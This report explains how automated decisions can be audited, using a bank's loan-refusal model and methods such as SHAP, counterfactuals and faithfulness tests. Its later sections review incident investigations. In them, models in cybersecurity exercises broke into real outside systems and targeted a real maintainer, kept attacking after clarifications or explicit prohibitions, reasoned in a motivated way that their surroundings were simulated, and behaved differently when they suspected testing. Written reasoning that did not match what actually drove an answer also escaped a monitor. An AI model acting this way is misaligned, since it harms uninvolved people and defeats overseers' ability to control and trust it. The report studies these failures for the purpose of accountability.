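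But rule B passes the regularity test as easily as rule A, as long as the bank refuses everyone in the listed postcodes. Kroll and colleagues say that a consistent procedure may still be bad policy, and they acknowledge that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. Like a hash chain, these methods also can't detect false inputs.

The argument still shows that an outsider can verify part of a bank's conduct without understanding its model. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) similarly defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not it is transparent or explainable.

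### Seeing inside a system without being able to change it

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the common assumption that people who can see inside a system can also govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency, and several apply to the bank. It could disclose everything to people who have no power over it, or release so many documents that nobody finds the one about the threshold. Its own engineers might see a fault without recognising it. Google's engineers had full access to the photo software that gave Black people an offensive label, and they still could not say precisely where the problem arose.

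Ananny and Crawford suggest looking inside a system and also across it, at the people, institutions and machines that make it up. At the bank, this would mean examining the loan officers' daily targets along with the model's weights.

*Transparent to whom* argues that disclosure also needs a critical audience, which is close to Bovens's requirement of a forum. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns about organisations that log a challenge only after the fact. If the bank launches its model on 1 March and records a validator's objection on 3 March, the entry proves that somebody heard the objection, but not that the objection could have stopped the launch.

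Ananny and Crawford argue on conceptual and historical grounds and don't measure how often disclosure fails. They show that seeing inside a system is not enough, but not that a forum can do without it. Even the scheme Kroll and colleagues propose relies on a court that can order the bank to reveal its model.

### Which questions each kind of evidence can answer

The table assumes an ordinary decision log, a replay with nothing changed, and a faithful explanation. Beyond these, one question requires payslips to check the income, and another requires a panel with the authority to reopen the case.

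| Question about the refusal | Log | Replay | Explanation | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bank score the application, and with which version? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does that version really give 0.15 for these inputs? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Did the two years in the job lower the score? | No | No, unless the bank changes the input | Yes | No |
| Is short job tenure an acceptable ground for refusal? | No | No | No, but it shows whether the bank relied on it | Yes |
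| Why is the threshold 0.5? | Only who approved it | No | No | Yes |
| Was the recorded income correct? | No | No | No | No |
| Who can change the decision? | No | No | No | No |

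## Explaining a scoring model's output

To tell the applicant what produced the 0.15, the bank needs either a model simple enough for people to understand or a method for explaining a complex one. It should choose before it receives any applications, because a complex model is hard to replace once lending depends on it.

### A model simple enough to read

Suppose the bank's model has three inputs: income in thousands, debt payments as a percentage of income, and years in the current job. One formula combines them:

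log-odds of approval = -1 + 0.04 × income - 0.05 × debt percentage + 0.1 × years in job

Log-odds are another way to express a probability. Zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the bank's threshold, and the bank refuses any applicant below zero. The applicant's sum is -1 + 1.6 - 2.5 + 0.2 = -1.7, which is a probability of 0.15.

An auditor can check this with a calculator. The formula also shows how the bank weighs its inputs against each other. Ten extra points of debt payments count as much against an applicant as 12,500 less in income. The formula has no input for illness, so an officer who knows the applicant has just returned from sick leave can tell that the score doesn't reflect the illness.

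Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions with serious consequences should use models people can read. Explaining a complex model usually means building a simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, a bank could use it in place of the complex model. If it matches the complex model for only 90% of applicants, a refused applicant can't tell whether they are among the 10% for whom it is wrong.

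An imitation can also predict the scores well while calculating them differently from the original model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted their own model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the journalists found a real pattern in the scores without showing how COMPAS calculated them.

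Complex models also give staff more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, over half of all forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS.

Rudin calls the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as most loan files. The main objection to simple models is that this trade-off would lead lenders to refuse more people who would have repaid. On a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the results helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing them significantly improved the predictions.

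Rudin (2025) gives a mathematical reason for this in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Some outcomes are noisy, meaning that the inputs don't fully determine them. Two borrowers with identical files may fare differently because one gets divorced. When outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Recognising a chair in a photo involves little noise, and complex neural networks do much better at it than simple models.

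A formula as plain as the bank's isn't always good enough. For example, the risk of default might fall with age and then level off, which a single weight can't represent. A generalised additive model (GAM) can handle this because it adds up a separate curve for each input, and people can still read each curve on a chart.

The evidence mostly supports Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven generalized additive models with seven common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Some methods were consistently better at predicting a number, but none was consistently best at choosing between two classes, such as repay and default, so a bank has to try several. This study didn't compare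 readable methods with complex models, so its results don't show how much accuracy a bank would give up by using a readable one.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies to critics such as Rudin that even an approximate explanation can be useful in science, because it can suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test. The bank's analysts could use explanations this way to investigate whether their model penalises people who have been ill. The applicant is in a worse position, having already been refused and being unable to run experiments on the model. Oh defends only scientific uses, so Oh and Rudin disagree less than their titles suggest.

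The bank should therefore start with a readable model and move to a complex one only if there is evidence that it predicts better. It can test both on past loans that were not used to build either. A gain of 30 correct predictions in 10,000 would hardly justify giving up a formula that every refused applicant can check, but a gain of 500 might.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that equally accurate models can differ dramatically in their predictions for individuals. The bank might have a second formula that is just as accurate but approves this applicant. It would then need a reason for using the first, even if the first is easy to read.

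### Attribution, counterfactuals and training data

A bank may still use a complex model, for instance because its supplier offers nothing else. The bank can explain each score afterwards in three main ways.

Feature attribution divides the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. A widely used method, SHAP, relies on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for games with several players. Here the inputs are the players:

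φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (d - |S| - 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) - v(S) ]

In this formula, φ(i) is the attribution for input i, and d is the number of inputs. S ranges over every group of inputs without i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others take their values from a comparison group, called the background. The formula averages how much v(S) changes when i is added to each S, weighted so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

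Suppose the comparison is with an average applicant, who has an income of 50,000, debt payments at 30% and six years in the job. The formula gives this person a probability of 0.525. Switching to the refused applicant's debt first lowers it to 0.289, a drop of 0.24. Switching income and job tenure first lowers it to 0.332, and switching debt after that lowers it to 0.154, a drop of only 0.18. Averaged over every order, the total fall of 0.37 divides into 0.21 for debt and 0.08 each for income and job tenure.

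The order makes no difference on the log-odds scale because the formula adds its terms. Each feature's attribution is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average value. For income, this is 0.04 × (40 - 50) = -0.4.

LIME, another common attribution method, generates artificial applicants similar to the real one, runs them through the model and fits a small linear formula to the results. The formula's weights describe how the model behaves for applicants like the real one.

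A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. The bank can find one by solving an optimisation problem:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 0.5 and x′ being possible

Here x is the real application and x′ is an altered one. Someone has to decide which changes count as possible, so that becoming younger is excluded, and how to measure the distance between x and x′. The applicant needs another 1.7 in log-odds. With the other inputs fixed, debt payments would have to fall by 34 percentage points, to 16%, or income would have to rise by 42,500, to 82,500.

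The search can also combine changes. Suppose the bank treats a 25,000 rise in income as equal in difficulty to a 20-point cut in debt payments, holds job tenure fixed and measures straight-line distance in those units. The nearest approved application then has an income of 61,250 and debt payments at 33%. If the bank judged extra income harder to obtain, the nearest approved application would combine a larger cut in debt payments with a smaller rise in income.

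A search can mislead if it treats linked inputs as independent. The applicant needs an income of 82,500 only if debt payments stay at 50% of income, which means they would rise from 20,000 to 41,250 a year. If the payments stay at 20,000, their share of income falls as income rises, and an income of about 61,000 is enough for approval. This difference matters if the bank mistakenly recorded an income of 60,000 as 40,000. With the correct income and the same payments, the score is 0.48, a very narrow refusal.

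Attribution and counterfactuals both take the trained model as given, while training-data attribution measures how past loans shaped the model. The influence of one past loan on the applicant's score is the score from a model trained on all the loans, minus the score from a model trained without that loan. Calculating this exactly for each of 10,000 loans would require training the model 10,000 more times, so practical methods estimate it.

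Removing one loan from the training data rarely changes a model much, but removing a group of loans can. Suppose a local factory closed and 300 recently hired workers defaulted. When the bank retrains its model without those loans, the weight on job tenure falls from 0.1 to 0.04 and the constant rises from -1 to -0.64. The applicant's score rises only to 0.19, so the bank would still refuse the loan. But its compliance team learns that more than half the weight on job tenure came from one local event, which weakens the case for counting short tenure against people elsewhere. A bank that bought its model may be unable to retrain it this way, because the supplier holds the training data.

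### Several true answers about one refusal

The bank's formula lets us calculate all these quantities exactly. The inputs listed still differ between explanations because each explanation addresses a different question. The table shows the changes in log-odds.

| Question | Calculation | Leading input |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the applicant score lower than an average applicant (50, 30, 6)? | Debt -1.0, income -0.4, job tenure -0.4 | Debt |
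| Why did the bank refuse this applicant but narrowly approve another (70, 45, 5)? | Income -1.2, job tenure -0.3, debt -0.25 | Income |
| Which input matters most per unit? | One more year in the job +0.1, one point less debt +0.05, 1,000 more income +0.04 | Job tenure |
| Which single change would be enough for approval? | Debt at 16% or an income of 82,500, each worth +1.7 | Debt or income |

Debt contributes most in the first comparison because the applicant's debt payments are 20 points above average. In the second, the other person's debt payments are nearly as high as the applicant's, but that person earns 30,000 more. In each comparison, the attributions correctly sum to the gap between the applicant's log-odds and the other person's, which is -1.8 in the first and -1.75 in the second.

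Whether two years in the job lowered the score depends on the length of employment used for comparison. Two years lowered the log-odds by 0.4 compared with six years, but raised them by 0.2 compared with having started today.

The differences can affect what the applicant does next. Someone who hears only that income was the main reason may look for a second job, when paying off a loan might be easier and would also lead to approval. The bank should therefore choose its comparison group before launch and name it in every explanation, for example "compared with the average applicant last year". Whoever supplies an explanation can manipulate it, so an assessor should be able to produce some explanations independently.

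### Testing an explanation by removing inputs

Inspecting a complex model doesn't show which explanation of its score is correct, so the bank has to test its explanations. A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation identifies as important and checks whether the score changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes two common versions. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score changes without the important inputs, and a large change supports the explanation. Sufficiency measures how much the score changes when only those inputs remain, and a small change is better.

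A model needs a value for every input, so "removing" one means replacing it. If the bank replaces the applicant's debt percentage with the average of 30, the score rises from 0.15 to 0.33. Replacing income with the average of 50,000 raises it only to 0.21, which confirms that debt has the larger effect. Keeping only the applicant's debt and using average values for the rest gives 0.29. Keeping only their income gives 0.43, which is much further from 0.15, so debt also matters more by this second test.

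The result reverses if the replacement values come from the narrowly approved applicant. Substituting that person's debt raises the score to 0.19, and substituting their income raises it to 0.38, so the test now supports income as the more important factor. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this problem is general, since the ranking of attribution methods in deletion tests depends heavily on the replacement values. A bank that explains scores by comparison with the average applicant should use the same comparison in its deletion tests and say so in its report.

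*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* finds that measures of faithfulness disagree, so a claim that explanations are "faithful" means little unless the supplier names the measure used. For a refusal letter that lists the three main reasons, comprehensiveness is a reasonable choice, because the applicant needs to know that those reasons affected the score.

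### Running the explanation again

An explanation should also stay much the same when the bank produces it twice. SHAP's explanations may vary too much, because it usually estimates attributions from a random sample of other people's records.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same trained model and applicant, each time with a new background of 100 records. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset with ten inputs, the input ranked first differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. A better way of choosing the background reduced this to 32%. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset, the input that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs.

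These changes barely affected a common measure of distance between explanations. Several inputs probably had similar attributions, so small shifts were enough to reorder them. Applicants mostly see a ranked list of reasons, so the bank should test the order of the attributions as well as their size. It should also test clear-cut refusals, because high-confidence predictions could have unstable explanations too.

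A stable explanation can still be wrong. Hwang and colleagues also tried a shortcut that replaces the background data with a few typical records. It gave much steadier results, but its top three inputs often differed from those calculated with the full training data. The bank could instead use the full data where practical and rerun a sample of explanations. If debt and income keep swapping ranks between runs, the bank should report that they mattered about equally.

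The way a bank prepares its data can change explanations too. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the model fixed and grouped one input, age, into bands. In 45–94% of cases, depending on the setting, SHAP's attribution for age changed substantially even though the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's attributions for age mostly changed no more than they did between ordinary reruns, but LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across reruns. If the bank stores ages or incomes in bands, its audit trail should record the bands' boundaries.

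Retraining is another source of instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of every input's overall importance to a model can be both faithful to the model and stable under retraining.

Suppose income and savings carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mostly on savings. A faithful ranking of income and savings has to change between the models, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them unless it reports a tie, which makes it incomplete.

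Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models reduced the reversals to below 1%, but it meant reporting ties. The average doesn't explain why the applicant was refused, because only one of those models scored the application. It is more useful for judging the bank's justification. If a random starting number decided whether income or savings mattered more, the bank can't claim that it had a considered reason for preferring one.

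### When two methods disagree

Banks may also compare explanation methods, which often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had come across explanations that disagreed. They meant that the explanations identified different inputs as most important, ranked them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One data scientist remembered a loan denial in which one explanation showed bankruptcy contributing to the denial and another showed it counting against the denial.

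Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, meaning that one method's order tended to reverse the other's. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

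Recent work on credit finds a milder form of the same problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs for a credit-risk model but ranked them differently. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical orders, though eight inputs are too few for a precise figure. LIME's top input, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. In a credit example from *XALIGN* (2026), three attribution methods agreed that being young had a positive effect, but at other ages one found almost no effect and the other two found mostly negative effects. *XALIGN* recommends presenting results as uncertain where methods disagree, which is better than choosing one method's result.

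Many of these conflicts are weak evidence about which method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods share a baseline and measure the same quantity. In the table above, debt, income and job tenure each come first in one row, although every calculation is exact. A bank with conflicting explanations should first check that both methods explain the same output, use the same inputs and make the same comparison, and then investigate any disagreement that remains. Agreement is only modest reassurance, because two methods that share an unsuitable comparison group can agree on an unhelpful answer.

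### What an attribution can't tell the applicant

Applicants are likely to read an attribution as advice. If income counted against them, they will expect a higher income to help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than a random guess. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, that have two properties:

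- The attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score for the comparison group.
- If the model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each attribution depends only on that input's effect.

Suppose a model uses only the number of credit cards a person has. An applicant with three cards scores 0.6. The average score is 0.3, so the attribution for the number of cards is +0.3. A fourth card might raise the score to 0.7 or lower it to 0.5, depending on the model. If nobody in the comparison group has four cards, the attribution is +0.3 in both cases, and the applicant can't tell from it whether to get another card.

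The theorem applies to models flexible enough to bend in this way, such as most neural networks. It doesn't apply to the bank's formula, where more income always helps by the same amount. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs in real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the applicant sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they also failed in many cases.

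A bank can answer the applicant's question directly by changing one input and rerunning the model. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model with ten inputs whose output can't change too steeply. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to an input moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That many runs is practical for most scoring models. A bank that wants to tell applicants what to change should therefore use a counterfactual search and confirm each suggestion by running it through the model, including any linked changes to other inputs.

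### Models whose reasons are known

The remaining test uses models whose correct explanation is already known. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of unit tests for explanation methods, notes that other measures usually give only a rough idea of how methods compare, because nobody knows the true attributions for a complex model.

An assessor can first test the explanation software on the bank's formula, loading the formula as if it were a complex model and asking for a comparison with the average applicant. The software should return -0.4 for income, -1.0 for debt and -0.4 for job tenure. If it returns anything else, the assessor should look for a mistake in the settings before trusting the software's explanations of real refusals.

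A second test uses the rule from the previous section that refuses anyone who has high debt payments or lives in a listed postcode. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. For an applicant who meets both conditions, a method that changes one input at a time gives each input a score of zero. The Shapley formula gives each input -0.5 when the applicant is compared with someone who meets neither condition. Shapley attribution therefore reveals the role of the postcode, which the simpler method misses.

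For a third test, the assessor can plant a rule that uses only the postcode, in data where postcode and debt are strongly correlated. An explanation that attributes a refusal to debt would sound reasonable to a loan officer, but it would be false. If a method gives that explanation, the bank should not use it to explain refusals. Passing all three tests doesn't prove that a method works on the bank's real model, which may behave in ways the planted rules don't cover.

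## Explaining what a language model or agent did

A language model is harder to explain than a scoring model because its input and output may each run to thousands of words, and it may answer the same question differently when asked again.

The bank's audit trail shows that the wrong income of 40,000 came from the supplier's income-checking agent, which treated eight monthly payslips as a full year's pay, but it doesn't show why. The agent may have missed that four months were absent, or it may have followed an instruction to count only documented pay. The bank needs to know which it was, because the supplier would fix the first fault by adding a check for missing months and the second by rewriting the instruction. Anthropic similarly says that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and proceeds.

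To investigate why a model acted as it did, an investigator can read what the model wrote about its own work, rerun the task with something changed to see what the model does, and examine the calculations inside it.

### The model's own account

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The income agent might write "eight payslips at 5,000 each, so annual income is 40,000". The bank can also ask the agent afterwards why it returned that figure. Both the chain of thought and the later answer look like explanations. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) notes that such reasoning sounds like something a tutor might say, which makes it easy to believe whether or not it matches what happened inside the model.

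To test whether a model's stated reasoning matches what led to its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably had an effect, and a faithful account should mention it. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 40 out of 100 questions and mentions the hint in its reasoning on 10 of those 40. Its score is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because there was no influence to report.

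Miles Turpin and three co-authors ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models chose A more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on some tasks. Their reasoning gave other grounds for choosing A and hardly ever mentioned the pattern. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) treats this as the foundational demonstration for modern language models.

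Turpin's models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to do this at length before every answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, explain their answers more accurately, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hints swayed the models, but the models frequently left them out of their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites rates of mention as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

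Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. Researchers can study a model without it, and the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. The bank should therefore keep the agent's reasoning in its records but shouldn't copy it into a refusal letter as the reason.

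Newer results show that an investigator who reads only a model's answers can miss hints that its reasoning acknowledges. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the reasoning that models write before answering with the answers that users see. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers contained acknowledgments of hints. For two other models, the figures were about 98% of reasoning texts and 3–5% of answers. These counts come from keyword matching, so they are only a rough measure of the gap. Even so, a bank that stores an agent's final messages and discards its reasoning would lose most of the acknowledgments.

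*Lie to Me* also found that models were less likely to acknowledge social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule. Loan files contain plenty of this pressure. For example, if an officer has written "looks like a refusal to me" at the top of an application, a language model that summarises the file may favour refusal without mentioning the note.

The measured faithfulness rate also depends on the method used to judge it. *Lie to Me* reported overall faithfulness of 69.7% with a language model as judge, while a second automatic method gave 82.6%. A supplier who quotes a single faithfulness percentage should therefore name the judge, the type of hint and the text the judge examined.

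### Asking the model afterwards

A direct question can bring out information that the model didn't volunteer. In more than 9,000 test cases on 11 models, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* found that the models almost never mentioned hints unprompted but did acknowledge them when asked. So it is worth asking the income agent whether any instruction affected its figure.

A model's answer about what it did depends heavily on how one asks. Anthropic found this in September 2026 while investigating how its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises were meant to be offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The investigators cut off the record at many points, inserted a question and sampled the model's reply. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27%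 when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

Follow-up questions made the model's answers less reliable. When Mythos 5's first answer allowed some chance of harm, often a hedge such as "10%", the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, its next answer contradicted the first by describing its surroundings as certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. Anthropic points out that two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of what the model believed.

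An investigator who relies on follow-up questions should ask each one in several wordings, sample many answers to each wording, and publish the exact questions. The model that answers is at best a copy resumed from the record, and it may be inferring what probably happened, as an outsider would.

### Why written reasoning is still evidence

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint tests count incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A network does many calculations at once, and a text written one word at a time has to leave most of them out. They used other measures to reassess reasoning that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, and in some models more than half of it passed. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning.

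The distinction is fair, but it helps researchers more than applicants. If a bank explains why it refused an application but leaves out the officer's note that decided the outcome, the remaining reasons are true but too minor to be of use to the applicant.

A better argument for written reasoning is that some tasks can't be done without it. A model can come to favour option A without writing anything down. But an agent that has to convert payslips from two currencies, drop a duplicate and add up the rest may need to write down its intermediate results, and the text is then part of the calculation because the agent reads it back later.

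The bank can test this. Suppose the agent's reasoning contains a subtotal of 22,500. The tester changes it to 12,500 and lets the model continue. If the final figure drops by 10,000, the model was using the subtotal. If it stays the same, the model reached the figure some other way, and the written steps deserve less trust.

Models also seem to be poor at deliberately disguising their chains of thought. OpenAI reports in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that current reasoning models have difficulty controlling what they write there, and it considers this reassuring for safety.

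But a model that hides nothing can still mislead a reader by reasoning badly. Anthropic tested whether an automatic monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have caught its incidents. The monitor would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor, like the model, treated this as true. A human reviewer with 200 files to read could make the same mistake.

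### Rerunning the task with something changed

As with the scoring model, an investigator can test a possible reason by changing one fact in a replay. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used this method to investigate an incident of its own.

In July 2026, UK AISI was running a cybersecurity exercise on Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs the model had gone beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it targeted the maintainer of a real software project, who had no connection to the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*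 (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

The transcripts settled what the model had done. They also offered an innocent explanation, since Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". Perhaps it had simply mistaken a real person for a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation as follows:

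1. They went back to a point just before a key action. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. This gave the researchers a natural place to change the facts available to the model.
2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones.
3. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, which made 225 trials per model.
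4. In these trials, the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the response to every action, so nothing reached the outside world.
5. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its conduct didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 trials. If its true rate of continuing were 88%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the true rate under these conditions was probably higher.

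If the mistake about the maintainer had caused the conduct, correcting that mistake should have reduced it. The result is therefore strong evidence that mistaken identity wasn't the whole explanation. It doesn't prove that Mythos 5 recognised the maintainer as real in July, when it had none of the 16 clarifications. The experiment showed what the model would have done with better information, not what it believed at the time.

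The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 trials (12%). With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

One weakness in the design, which Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, is that people normally put limits in a model's instructions, not in a summary of its earlier work. Anthropic's September experiments suggest that placement matters. A reminder of what was in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read before acting, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Some of the clarifications in AISI's summaries may have become less effective in the same way, although this wouldn't explain why the model gave the right answers when asked.

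### Reasons that pointed one way

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. It often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and they catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons that models gave for this. One was that the system clock showed a date in 2026, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. Another was that the maintainer's project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use.

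All the invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model finish its task. If these were careless mistakes, some should have favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this pattern a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured models that complete tasks. They admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they had no details of the training.

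Anthropic found a similar bias in its own incident. It took each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools and asked a separate copy of the model, with no knowledge of the task, whether the result came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly labelled about 1% as real.

The bank could use this test. If 48 of 50 fresh copies of the income agent detect that eight payslips don't cover a year, the agent was able to spot the gap. Something in the task must then have led it to ignore the gap or not check for one.

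### Choosing the right fact to change

If a replay doesn't change the model's conduct, the investigator may have tested the wrong reason for it. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, so the investigators tested two possible reasons for the attack, the realism of the target and permission to access it.

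| Change to the record | Reruns in which the model still accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A registration record of a business that had existed for years | About 67% |
| A banner on the system stating that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The lack of permission affected the model's behavior much more than further proof that the company was real, which had almost no effect. An investigator who had tested only realism might have concluded that nothing would stop the model. Based on the results in the table, developers should state plainly what a model is allowed to access or change.

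The same approach could settle the question about the income agent. Suppose the supplier reruns the payslip check 50 times in each of three conditions. The agent returns the wrong figure of 40,000 in 46 runs when instructed to "use documented income only", in 44 runs when a note adds that four payslips are missing, and in 5 runs without the instruction. The instruction accounts for most of the errors, and a check for missing payslips would have prevented very few of them.

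### What a rerun can get wrong

The number of reruns matters because any recorded run is only one of many that could have happened. An internal research model at Anthropic broke into outside systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the investigators reran up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of attempts, so the recorded stop was weaker evidence of good judgement than it first appeared. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have stopped within 200 actions about two times in three. If the chances were linked, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which was the case.

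Models can also detect that they are in a rerun. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, the model's reasoning included a statement in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may behave differently in those scenarios than on a real system.

A model can also look better behaved because it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious step in 60% of runs on those scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, so the researchers say they can't confidently attribute the decline to better behaviour.

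The wording of questions also affected the results here. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they had answered yes. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, there was clear evidence of this gap between answer and action for only three. A report that a model "acted against its own judgement" therefore has to include the question that elicited the judgement.

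### Reading the model's internals

Reruns show which facts change a model's behavior, but not how those facts lead to the behavior. To find that out, researchers study the numbers inside the network while it runs.

A model's own account of these calculations can be false. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the total at about 92, and another determined from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Together these gave the correct answer, 95, which is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. This explanation was false, but it was what a reader would have expected, so nobody could have detected the error from the text.

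Explaining an agent's work over 1,900 actions is very different from tracing one short sum. For its September investigation, Anthropic used two tools that can cover a long record. A natural language autoencoder turns the network's internal state at one moment into a paragraph of English. The template lens measures how closely that state resembles the average state just before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

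Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's paragraph indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. The template lens showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of the positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Both results suggest that the model may have registered doubts that it didn't write down.

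Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own, and that seems right. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the gap between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. Some descriptions also have an innocent interpretation. The autoencoder once described the model as "building a justification for continuing" while the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the description may only have summarised the text.

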